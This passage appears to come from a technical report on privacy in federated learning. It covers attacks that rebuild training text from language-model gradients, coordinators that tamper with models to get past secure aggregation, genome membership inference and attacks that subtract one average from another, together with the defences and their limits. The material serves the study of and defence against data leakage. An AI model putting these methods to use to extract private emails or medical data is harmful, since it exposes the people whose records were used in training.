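| Film reviews | 512 × 16 | 10.7 times | 42 (8%) |
| Medical papers | 512 × 16 | 10.7 times | 76 (15%) |

In the first of these tests, the attack recovered 51 sentences before any subtraction and another 49 in seven more passes. The recovered emails included a name with a home address and a message about a doctor's appointment.

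The attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. These two maximums may come from different runs. The only main configuration at exactly four times is GPT-J-6B with 16 participants who each contribute 64 sentences of 16 tokens. If the 80.2% comes from that configuration, the attacker recovered about 821 of 1,024 sentences.

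Spreading the same amount of text over more participants made little difference. With 512 sentences in total, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 participants contributed eight each, and 40.8% when four participants contributed 128 each. The attack also needs little computing power. On one graphics card, it recovered at least 84% of 64 sentences in 11 to 19 minutes.

Most of the sentences were very short, since 16 tokens is only about a dozen words. In a separate test, the attack recovered all 32 emails when they were cut off at 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96. Only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct at 64 tokens and 67% at 96, so the abstract's claim of 100% precision does not hold for longer text.

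DAGER and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any of these tests, even below the hidden dimension. This result may understate how much DAGER recovers. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence when the model is trained to predict the next token, so a sentence that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure.

### What the attack depends on

The attack needs full fine-tuning, in which participants train every parameter, including the embedding table. It also assumes that the coordinator takes a plain average of single gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues varied several of the training settings, using 128 film-review sentences and Pythia-160M:

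| Change | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Average weighted by the amount of data | 101 |
| Clipped gradients | 100 |
| 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates | Unchanged |
| FedAdam in place of the plain update | 0 |
| Random noise, at every level tested | 0 |

The result for local steps is surprising because the method treats the whole update as one gradient. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning moved the model so little that later gradients resembled the first. DAGER's results fit this explanation. After ten passes over 16 reviews in small batches, its score was 95% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 84% at the higher rate of 0.0005.

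FedAdam is an update rule that rescales each parameter's change. In the first round it keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry, so the attacker can't recover the average by division. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

The attack's success depends most on the type of network. Pythia and GPT-J run the attention and feed-forward layers of each block side by side, so the feed-forward input at each position depends on a single token and the attacker can compute it. Most open models run attention first, which mixes in the surrounding text. These models required a reduced version of the attack. On GPT-2, it found only one to three of 128 sentences, depending on the dataset, and a third of the sentences it accepted across all GPT-2 tests were wrong. On Mistral-7B, it recovered seven of 32 sentences in a small test. The strong results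 therefore apply to a minority of models, though other designs can also leak sentences.

### Why hiding updates from the coordinator is not enough

Shrikanth and colleagues refer to malicious adversaries in their abstract, but the participant in their threat model is honest-but-curious. It trains normally, returns a genuine gradient and does its calculations afterwards on its own computer, so the coordinator has no misconduct to detect.

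Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator, does not prevent this attack, because the attacker uses only the average of the updates, which participants still receive in the model. The developer's inventory should therefore cover what each participant receives as well as what it sends. If the participants are competing banks or law firms, one of them may have a stronger motive to try the attack than the coordinator does.

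The attacker does not learn which participant wrote a sentence unless the federation has only two participants or the text identifies the writer, as an email signature or a hospital's name often would.

Noise that the coordinator adds to the combined update helps protect against other participants, who see only the noisy result. It could not protect Gboard's users from a coordinator that looked at individual updates first. Very large rounds also help, since recovery approaches zero as the amount of text grows. The attacker also needs the models from before and after a round, which a hospital that joins every round will have but a phone that takes part once may not.

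### Whether a little noise is enough

The zero result under noise is less reassuring than it looks. The attack accepts a sentence only if its gradients fit within a narrow tolerance, and noise can make this check fail even when most of the information survives. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this for DAGER's test.

DAGER either accepts or rejects a candidate. TIGER starts with random numbers in place of an embedding and adjusts them to bring the network's internal values closer to the span of the observed gradient. For an internal value $z$ and its nearest point in the span, $Pz$, the attacker reduces

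$$\sum_{l=1}^{15}\left|\frac{z_l}{|z_l|}-P_l\,\frac{z_l}{|z_l|}\right|^2$$

over the first 15 layers. It then picks the vocabulary token closest to the result. An error in one layer matters less because the other layers also guide the search.

Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model that runs attention first. The attacker was an honest-but-curious coordinator that saw one participant's gradient and knew the number and length of the texts. Without noise, on eight texts of 16 tokens, DAGER scored 86% and TIGER 92%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each gradient entry reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER still scored 84%. Storing the gradients in a common lower-precision format also reduced DAGER's score to zero on batches of four, and lowered TIGER's by less than five percentage points.

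Stronger noise weakened the attack. At 0.001, TIGER's score was 71% for a single text but 19% for eight, and some of that 19% may be common words. Noise barely affected the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions until it exceeded 0.01. A developer could therefore add about ten times as much noise as the strongest level in the attack tests with little loss of accuracy, at least on that task. These experiments did not include a privacy budget calculation, so they do not show how TIGER would perform against a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

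TIGER tolerates some noise, but it has the same hidden-dimension limit as DAGER, so it cannot handle a large average. Kalikman and colleagues did not test it with secure aggregation. The fellow-participant attack can handle a large average but not noise. A later attack might handle both.

### When participants train only an adapter

Fine-tuning a whole language model is expensive, so many federations freeze it and train a small add-on, or adapter. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

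$$W=W_0+AB$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank $r$, the shorter dimension of $A$ and $B$, is 16, then $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Participants return gradients only for $A$ and $B$.

LoRA makes DAGER's test much harder, because the limit on the number of tokens falls from the hidden dimension to the rank. Petrov and colleagues still scored about 95% on batches of four film reviews with a rank of 256. But Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, point out that the rank usually lies between 1 and 64, so one ordinary sentence may exceed it. Their attack gets around the limit, but it requires a malicious coordinator that sends out a tampered model and adapter. With a rank of 4, they recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts and 42 to 52% from batches of 64. A participant that checked the tampered model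 could notice that it is useless for its real task.

An honest-but-curious coordinator can recover much of the training text from the gradients of another type of adapter, which passes the data through a narrow layer and expands it again. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, divided the narrow layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients, as in the attacks on table rows, and used the results in a span test. They recovered batches of 128 texts almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B. With the smaller GPT2-Large, the attack worked on batches of 32 texts but failed completely on batches of 64 in two of the three datasets.

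The attack can recover no more distinct tokens than the narrow layer has neurons. In the main experiments, that layer was half the width of the hidden dimension, which is large for an adapter, and narrower layers leaked less. Chen and colleagues state that their attack would not directly apply to other types of adapter, so these results are weak evidence about LoRA.

Other evidence suggests that LoRA reduces leakage without preventing it. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports accurate recovery of text, including its order, under several adapter methods. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from LoRA updates using an image generator. Their attack improved when participants also trained the parameters that encode each patch's position, but designers can easily avoid training those parameters. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*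 (2024) tests an attack that extracts personal details such as those in emails. The attack extracted less as batches grew from 2 to 128 texts, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

The fellow-participant attack would not work unchanged on a LoRA federation, because it needs the gradients of the embedding and output tables, which LoRA normally freezes. A team that also trains those tables, perhaps to add specialist vocabulary, would give the attacker part of what the attack needs.

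## When the coordinator alters the model, and what secure aggregation hides

Most of the attacks described so far need a single participant's update, and many fail once the coordinator sees only the sum of several. Secure aggregation is the usual way to limit the coordinator to this sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes its most influential version. The protocol hides individual updates well, but participants compute them from a model that the coordinator supplies, and a coordinator that alters this model can make the sum reveal one person's record.

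### How the masks cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 8 and 4, and the coordinator should learn only the total. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the coordinator doesn't know. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. The masks here are 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 7 for B and C:

| Hospital | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
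|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10, +3 | 18 |
| B | 8 | −10, +7 | 5 |
| C | 4 | −3, −7 | −6 |

The coordinator adds 18, 5 and −6 and gets the correct total, 17, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

In the real protocol, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 100, C would send 94 instead of −6, and the total of 117 would become 17. If every mask from 0 to 99 is equally likely, C was equally likely to send 94 whatever number it held, so the 94 alone reveals nothing about that number.

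A model update can have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own masks. To avoid exchanging such long lists, each pair agrees on a short secret and expands it with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. The pair agrees on the secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A chooses a private number $a$ and publishes $g^a$, while B chooses $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Both can then compute

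$$(g^b)^a=(g^a)^b=g^{ab}$$

The coordinator passes along the published values but can't compute $g^{ab}$ from them, because the arithmetic takes place in a system where recovering $a$ from $g^a$ is infeasible.

### Participants that drop out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the coordinator receives only 18 and 5. These add up to 23, although A and B together hold 13. The extra 10 comes from the masks A and B share with C.

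To prepare for dropouts, each participant splits its private key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other participant. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the coordinator their shares of C's key, and the coordinator recomputes C's masks and subtracts the 10.

With this repair, if C was merely slow and its −6 arrives later, the coordinator can remove the masks and read the 4. A malicious coordinator could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore made each participant add another mask, generated from a private seed, and distribute shares of that seed too. The other participants reveal shares of C's key if C dropped out, or of its private seed if it did not, but never both.

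A coordinator could still tell half the participants that C had dropped out and the other half that it hadn't. If $t$ is more than half the cohort, neither group is large enough for this to work. The threshold must be higher if some participants might help the coordinator, because they would hand over both kinds of share. For 1,000 participants, the formulas give:

| Who cheats | Minimum threshold $t$ | Dropouts tolerated | Honest updates in the sum |
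|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator alone | 501 | 499 | At least 501 |
| The coordinator and up to 333 participants | 667 | 333 | At least 334 |

The guarantee is much weaker in a small federation. With four hospitals, the threshold against collusion is three and one hospital may collude, so the coordinator could obtain the sum of just two honest hospitals' updates.

The protocol is practical for large updates. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit values each, a participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts add more computation for the coordinator. In a simulation with 500 participants and 100,000 values each, its computation took about two seconds if everyone stayed and 62 seconds if 10% left.

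### Willow

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol requires phones to stay connected through several rounds of messages. If ten phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first may have disconnected by then. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a Google protocol presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, lets each participant send a single message whenever it is ready.

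A small committee, which could be other phones or a few servers, publishes an encryption key. Each participant encrypts its update with its own fresh key, encrypts that key with the committee's key, and sends both results to the coordinator. The coordinator adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the sum of the keys, which can decrypt only the sum of the updates.

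In a simplified version, the hospitals could hide 5, 8 and 4 by adding the keys 20, 31 and 12. The coordinator receives 25, 39 and 16, which add up to 80. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 63, and subtracting this from 80 gives the hospitals' total, 17.

The work done by Willow's committee does not grow with the length of the update, and a participant with 100,000 values uploads less than 500 kilobytes. However, a majority of the committee must be honest. Protection against a malicious coordinator also requires verifiers, most of whom must be honest, to check that the coordinator includes each contribution at most once and isn't asking the committee to decrypt one person's update. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a competing design that avoids some of this complexity, counts two setup rounds and two decryption rounds for Willow's committee.

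*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) closes a gap in Willow's security proof involving corrupted participants who build their encrypted keys from other people's. It also makes the verifiers' work much lighter. For eight million participants, they check a proof smaller than 60 kilobytes in less than a second.

### What the sum still reveals

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the coordinator learns nothing beyond what it can infer from the sum, but the sum can still reveal a lot. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a membership test for medical institutions that jointly compute a set of patterns in immune cells. The test measures how closely the patterns fit a given donor's data. The fit tends to be better for donors whose data helped produce the patterns, so someone who already has a donor's measurements can guess whether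 that donor took part. Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the final patterns and the donor's measurements.

Pharmaceutical companies that trained drug-discovery models together faced a similar risk. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), a malicious company could learn from the combined update that one of the partners had used a particular training sample, but not which partner. The project added legal controls and considered the remaining risk acceptable. Secure aggregation also made it harder to measure how useful each company's data had been.

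This anonymity lasts only while every participant takes part in every round. In the hospital example, if C misses a round and the total falls from 17 to 13, the coordinator can infer that C's number was 4. Real updates change between rounds, so subtraction gives only a rough answer. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that membership inference is more accurate when the attacker separates out selected features of the updates, rather than whole updates, and combines the evidence from many rounds.

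A coordinator can also fill the cohort with fake participants. If 999 of 1,000 participants are fake and send zeros, the sum is the real participant's update, even though the cohort meets every threshold. Bonawitz and colleagues' protection against a malicious coordinator therefore relies on a trusted directory that ties each key to a registered participant.

The directory stops the coordinator from impersonating registered participants, but the coordinator can still register many fake ones. Whoever runs the directory therefore has to check that each entry belongs to a separate, real device or organisation. Hospitals in a small federation can confirm one another's keys directly, but phone users can't. If the coordinator's own company certifies the phones, users have to trust the company that the protocol was meant to restrain. Willow doesn't require certified keys for participants. Bell-Clark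 and colleagues acknowledge that this makes fake participants possible and suggest differential privacy to limit the damage.

### How an altered model singles out a record or a participant

Proofs of secure aggregation assume that an attacker can't control the numbers that honest participants submit. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, pointed out that federated learning breaks this assumption, because the coordinator influences every update through the model it sends out. The proofs are still correct, but they cover only the step that adds the updates together.

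*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) exploits this by adding a layer that sorts records into bins by a simple measurement, such as the average brightness of an image. If an image is alone in its bin, the coordinator can calculate it exactly, much as it could calculate a table row that was the only one to activate a neuron. The coordinator needs to know roughly how the measurement varies across participants' data and, unless the model already has a suitable layer, must be able to add one.

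With 128 bins, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. The average PSNR was 75.8 dB, compared with 12.9 dB for an earlier gradient-matching attack on a batch of eight.

Larger batches don't solve the problem. Suppose one bin is narrow enough that each of $n$ records has a one-in-$n$ chance of landing in it. The probability that exactly one record does so is

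$$n\cdot\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-1}\approx\frac1e\approx 37\%$$

For large $n$, this hardly changes as the batch grows. Fowl and colleagues more cautiously estimate one recovered record for every four batches. They recovered a photograph of a minibus from an average over 16,384 images, using a layer that made the network only about 1% larger.

The attack works equally well on 1,000 records from one participant and on 100 records from each of ten. Secure aggregation therefore hides only which participant each record came from, and in this case the minibus's licence plate might have revealed that too. After eight local steps at a low learning rate, a modified layer still produced identifiable copies of 70% of 64 images.

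Other attacks change the model's parameters. *Hear No Evil*, a 2025 University of Toronto study by Wang and Li, reviews several. In Wen and colleagues' 2022 attack, the coordinator alters the last layer so that records of one chosen class produce much larger gradients than the rest. If the batch contains one such record, its gradient dominates the sum. LOKI (2024) adds a layer and alters the convolutional filters so that the attack works even after several local steps.

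SEER, also from 2024, avoids hand-made changes to the model, which might look suspicious. It instead trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that picks out one image, such as the darkest in the batch. Barring ties, a batch of any size has exactly one darkest image. Wang and Li report that SEER isolated a single image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512.

Pasquini and colleagues singled out a participant instead of a record. In their attack, the coordinator sends the genuine model to the target and gives everyone else a model that produces a zero gradient whatever their data. In the hospital example, A and B would contribute 0 instead of 5 and 8, and the "sum" would be C's 4. The attack works for any cohort size, even with perfect cryptography. The coordinator gets an individual update, knows who sent it, and can use any of the attacks from the previous sections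 on it.

A stealthier version alters very few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, and uses them to test whether the target's data have a chosen property. Both versions require the coordinator to send different models to participants in the same round, and the participants' software to accept any model it receives. Pasquini and colleagues compare this to an ordinary security flaw in which a program fails to check its input.

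### Whether participants would notice

Wang and Li argue that these attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. For example, if the coordinator adds a layer that is missing from the participant's own copy of the architecture, the usual functions for loading a model's parameters either report an error or ignore the layer, in which case it has no effect.

This is a good argument for participants that have their own copy of the training program. But phones typically download that program too, so the coordinator may supply the architecture. The argument also doesn't help with models for tabular data, which often already start with a fully connected layer, so the coordinator would only have to change that layer's parameters.

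To detect changed parameters, a participant can check whether one record dominates its gradient. An existing test takes the length $|g_i|$ of each record's gradient and divides the largest by the sum of the others:

$$\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\sum_i|g_i|-\max_i|g_i|}$$

Four records with lengths 1, 1, 1 and 9 give a ratio of 3, well above the alarm level of 1. Wang and Li found that Wen and colleagues' attack raised the ratio from 0.027 to infinity. But the ratio stayed close to zero under Fowl and colleagues' attack, which separates many records without making any of them dominant.

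Wang and Li therefore designed a more general check, which a participant runs before local training:

1. Take five training steps on 128 randomly chosen local records.
2. After each step, note the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target. For batch-normalisation layers, use the layer's outputs instead.
3. Compare each new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier ones, using the score $Z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$.
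4. If any score exceeds a preset limit, refuse to take part in the round.

The check took less than 0.9 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. When Wang and Li applied Wen and colleagues' attack to a ResNet-18, the scores for the last layer's biases reached about 97.5 billion after one step. In an untouched ResNet-18, the highest scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training.

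The difference is enormous, but Wang and Li give scores for only this one attack and do not report the limit they used or a false alarm rate. The attack's scores for the last layer's weights were around 2,160, within the untouched model's range. This is weak evidence for their claim that the check can handle every known attack of this kind.

They give no detection results for SEER, arguing instead that it would rarely work in practice because it relies on batch normalisation and a single local step. But many image networks still use batch normalisation, and Fan and colleagues found that published federated projects often take a single step.

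A participant also can't detect every attack on its data by checking its own model. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the target receives the genuine model, and only the other participants, whose own data aren't at risk, could notice the tampering. If enough of them refused to take part, the cohort would fall below the threshold and the coordinator would learn nothing.

None of these studies reports a deployed phone or hospital system that runs such checks. Pasquini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing implementations did not prevent their attack. A hospital with technical staff could probably adopt the Toronto check fairly easily. A phone could run it only if the app's developer built it in, and that developer is often the coordinator.

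An altered model is more likely to be caught if different companies control the model and the phone software. Fowl and colleagues considered an organisation that trains its own model through someone else's federated learning service. The service's operator could inspect the model before any phone runs it.

### Controls that follow from the attacks

No single control covers all of these attacks:

| Control | What it prevents | What remains possible |
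|---|---|---|
| A fixed architecture that others can inspect | Added layers | Changed parameters in existing layers |
| Proof that everyone received the same model | A special model for one participant | A harmful model for everyone |
| A minimum cohort size | Sums of very few updates | Isolating one record, or inventing participants |
| Independent certification of keys | Invented participants | Collusion by real ones |
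| Noise added before anyone sees the sum | Confident inferences about one participant, if the privacy budget is small | Leakage that a large budget allows |

Participants, or an auditor they trust, should keep their own copy of the architecture and reject any model that doesn't match it. They should also check for wide, fully connected layers near the input, where changed parameters can expose the most data.

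The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends verifying that all participants have the same model. They can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any parameter changes. Hospitals can compare hashes directly. Phones usually communicate only through the coordinator, so they would need signed messages or a public log that the coordinator can't edit.

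Participants could also build the check into the masks. Each pair would derive its mask from both its shared secret and the model's hash. If A and B received different models, A might add 10 while B subtracted 42, and the coordinator would get a meaningless total.

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) checks the combined model that the coordinator returns. Suppose two participants hold the updates (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the correct sum is (4, 3). After the coordinator commits to its result, the participants derive a random vector from that result, say (2, 5). They multiply each update by this vector entry by entry and add the products, which gives 12 and 11, a total of 23. The same calculation on the correct sum also gives 23. With the same vector, an altered result of (4, 4) would give 28, which doesn't match.

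The check assumes that participants follow the protocol. Pasquini and colleagues add that verifying a sum is pointless if the coordinator then computes the new model alone, because the coordinator could tamper with it. Participants would have to apply the verified sum to the model themselves.

The participants' own software should enforce the minimum cohort size. That minimum should count only honest, certified participants who remain after the maximum permitted number of dropouts. A federation of four hospitals can't make its cohort much larger, so it depends more on noise and on contracts between its members.

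Each participant can add a small part of the noise before masking its update, so that the coordinator never sees the sum without noise. Alternatively, protected hardware of the kind Google uses in its 2026 keyboard system could add the noise. Gboard's server added noise with a standard deviation of 35. If the 6,500 phones had added it in equal shares instead, each phone's noise would have had a standard deviation of $35/\sqrt{6500}\approx0.43$. Altering the model would not remove the phones' noise, as long as their software adds it regardless of what the model produces.

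Fake participants would remove most of the shared noise. If 6,499 of the phones were fake, they would add no noise, and the coordinator would see the one real phone's update with one-eightieth of the intended noise. Shi and colleagues describe an attack that used fake devices this way to defeat both secure aggregation and shared noise, so a developer who relies on shared noise also needs independently certified keys.

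## Statistics, metrics and intermediate outputs: what genome studies showed

Engineers usually apply secure aggregation and noise to model updates, but often leave averages, counts and accuracy scores without either because they seem harmless. Geneticists assumed the same of the averages they published until *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that such averages can reveal whether a person took part in a study.

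### Finding one person in a table of averages

People's DNA differs at many known positions, or markers. Most markers come in two variants, A and B, and everyone has two copies of each marker, so the share of A in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. Studies that look for genetic causes of a disease compare patients with healthy volunteers at hundreds of thousands of markers. Many of these studies published the average share of A in each group, called the allele frequency.

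The attacker needs the target's own DNA profile $Y$, the study's frequencies $M$, and the frequencies $Pop$ in a similar reference population. For each marker, the attacker computes

$$D=|Y-Pop|-|Y-M|$$

$D$ is positive if the target is closer to the study than to the population. If $Pop$ is 0.30, $M$ is 0.31 and the target has two copies of A, then $D=0.70-0.69=0.01$. If the target has no copies of A, $D=0.30-0.31=-0.01$.

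A single marker provides almost no evidence. In a study of 1,000 people, chance moves a frequency of 0.30 by about 0.01, while the target's presence moves it towards $Y$ by only about 0.0003 on average. But the target's presence always pushes $D$ up, whereas chance pushes it in either direction equally often, so the chance effects largely cancel across markers. Over 50,000 independent markers of this kind, the target's effects add up to about 15, and the chance effects add up to only about 2 because they grow with the square root of the number of markers.

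The final test divides the average of $D$ by its expected random error, where $s$ is the number of markers:

$$T=\frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

In this example $T$ would be about 6, which chance would almost never produce.

Homer and colleagues were mainly interested in crime scenes, where many people may have left DNA on one surface. They mixed DNA from known people in the laboratory and measured the mixtures at about 500,000 markers. The test identified every contributor to the mixtures of more than 40 people, including some who had contributed well under 1% of the DNA, and produced no false positives. Published frequencies should be easier to attack because they contain less measurement noise.

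Studies published separate frequencies for patients and healthy volunteers, so finding someone in the patient group also revealed their diagnosis. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the summary files of individual studies from its public databases and required researchers to apply for access. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew data, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). NIH knew of no case of anyone using the method against its data. But 140 people and institutions had already downloaded the files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, and there was no way to get them back.

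Geneticists and ethicists disagreed about how to respond. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009), George Church argued that researchers should stop promising anonymity and ask volunteers to consent to full disclosure. Martin Bobrow preferred to keep the restrictions and make it illegal to re-identify people.

### How reliable the test is

Everyone in the original experiments was in either the mixture or the reference sample, so the experiments did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag someone in neither group. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) tried the test on 2,287 women from a breast cancer study and kept 200 of them out of both groups. At a threshold that should have flagged 5% of those 200, the test flagged 138, or 69%.

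One cause is that people inherit neighbouring markers together, so the test counts the same chance effect many times. The test can also mistake a difference in ancestry for participation. With only 50,000 markers, the false positive rate fell to 21% and the test still detected 96% of participants. Even then, an attacker with 1,000 DNA profiles, one of them from a participant, would probably flag that person and about 210 non-participants.

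The test works much better if the attacker already knows that the target took part. It assigned 2,083 of the 2,087 women in the two groups to the right one, which reveals who had breast cancer.

Better statistics also reduce the false positives, as Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, showed. In simulations where everyone came from one population, their regression test kept the rate at about 5 to 7%. Its power depends on the number of independent markers $m$, the number of people in the study $N$ and the size of the reference sample $N^*$:

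$$\lambda=\frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{N^*}{N+N^*}$$

A $\lambda$ of about 6 is enough to detect 80% of participants with 5% false positives. A $\lambda$ of about 50 detects 99% with one false positive in a million. The human genome has roughly 50,000 independent common markers, and with that number the test detected these shares of participants:

| People in the study | Reference sample of 1,000 | Reference sample of 10,000 | Population frequencies known exactly |
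|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 48% | 71% |

Small groups are the most exposed. With a very large reference sample, 600 independent markers would be enough to detect 80% of the participants in a study of 100. The same reasoning applies to averages of other measurements, though few patient tables have hundreds of independent columns.

Small groups are common in a federation because each hospital returns its own averages. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a total over all hospitals can be safe even when one hospital's partial result is not, and therefore proposes secure aggregation.

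In 2018 NIH announced that it would reopen most of its summary data. According to NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, the agency still knew of no one who had been matched to a study in this way outside research demonstrations. NIH kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits.

Older attacks require the target's DNA profile, which has probably helped keep the risk low, but newer ones can work without it. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* (2021) presents a way to detect a rare sequence of linked markers in a database without having anyone's full genome.

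Adding noise to the statistics and limiting how many are shared both help protect participants. In *Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data* (2026), with a privacy budget of 3 and 100 markers, an attack detected fewer than 5% of participants at a threshold that also flagged 5% of outsiders, which is no better than guessing. With more markers, the attack's success rate stayed below 40% in a dataset of 400 people.

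### Subtracting one average from another

Two averages can reveal one person's exact value if the groups differ by that person. Suppose a hospital reports that its 41 patients have a mean age of 63.0. One patient leaves, and the next report gives a mean of 62.5 for 40 patients. The coordinator multiplies each mean by the number of patients and subtracts:

$$41\times63.0-40\times62.5=2583-2500=83$$

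The patient who left is 83. A rule against averages over fewer than ten people would not prevent this, because both groups are much larger than that.

Rounding helps only if it is coarse. If the hospital had rounded both means to one decimal place, the patient could be any age from 79 to 87. If it had rounded them to whole years, the calculated age could be wrong by about 40 years in either direction.

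If the system answers questions about subsets, the coordinator may be able to work out a patient's age without waiting for that patient to leave. The coordinator can ask for the mean age of all patients, and then of all patients except those from a village where only one patient lives.

### How DataSHIELD checks results

DataSHIELD is an open-source system that lets an analyst compute statistics across several hospitals without seeing their records. The analyst's computer acts as the coordinator, although DataSHIELD calls it the "client" and the hospitals' computers "servers", the reverse of most federated learning papers. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, describe the checks that each hospital's computer applies by default:

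- It refuses to return a table if any non-empty cell has fewer than three people, or to create a subset with fewer than three rows.
- It refuses to fit a regression with more parameters than a third of the number of records, because such a model could reproduce individual records.
- It accepts only approved commands, and none of them prints the data.
- It withholds a regression's predicted values and errors for individual patients.
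- It blurs scatter plots with noise or by averaging neighbouring points.
- It logs every command permanently, and only the hospital can read the log.

Hospitals can change the thresholds, but analysts cannot. Many data custodians require at least five or ten people per cell, while a study of a rare disease may have to allow cells with just one. A refusal also reveals information, since it suggests that some cell contains only one or two people.

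A minimum count doesn't prevent subtraction, because each result meets the minimum on its own. DataSHIELD can block the commands that analysts would use to build nearly identical subsets, but its default mode, "banana", allows them. To block them, a hospital has to choose "avocado" or the stricter "non-permissive" mode. Avraam and colleagues also advise hospitals to load a fixed snapshot of their data, which would prevent the change from 41 to 40 patients in the example.

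Minimum counts are harder to apply when each patient has several rows. *dsOMOP* (2025) connects DataSHIELD to hospital databases that store each measurement in its own row. If a check counted rows instead of patients, three blood tests from one patient would satisfy a minimum of three.

Maximum values need special treatment because each one comes from a single person. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that needs the longest follow-up time at each hospital. The hospital adds a random positive number to this time before sending it, so the analyst gets a usable upper limit without learning any patient's exact time.

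### An attack that passed the checks

Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, recovered a whole column of data from DataSHIELD using only results that passed its checks. They used covariance, a measure of how two columns vary together. For a private column $x$ with $n$ patients and a column $y$ that the analyst has made up, it is

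$$\text{Cov}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n-1}\left(x\cdot y-n\,\bar x\,\bar y\right)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means. The analyst can obtain everything except $x\cdot y$, and so can solve for it. Suppose three patients are aged 50, 60 and 82, with a mean of 64, and the analyst uploads the column (1, 0, 0). The covariance is −7, so $x\cdot y=2\times(-7)+64=50$, the first patient's age.

DataSHIELD would have blocked such a small group and a column with a single 1, so Huth and colleagues uploaded columns of random decimals. Each covariance gave them one equation in all the patients' values, and $n$ different columns gave enough equations to find all $n$ values. They recovered the body mass index of 250 synthetic patients with errors of no more than $2\times10^{-12}$.

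The attack also worked in TensorFlow Federated, Google's framework for experiments. For platforms that accept PyTorch models, including NVIDIA FLARE, Huth and colleagues demonstrated a version that hides the made-up column inside a regression model. Those platforms rely on human reviewers to notice it.

An analyst who could repeat the questions could average out the noise added to each answer. A privacy budget stopped this attack, but a single covariance used up the whole budget. Huth and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is impractical for standard statistics. However, their largest budget was about 1.1, which is strict compared with the 13.69 Google accepted for one of Gboard's models. A looser budget might permit some ordinary analysis, but it would weaken the protection.

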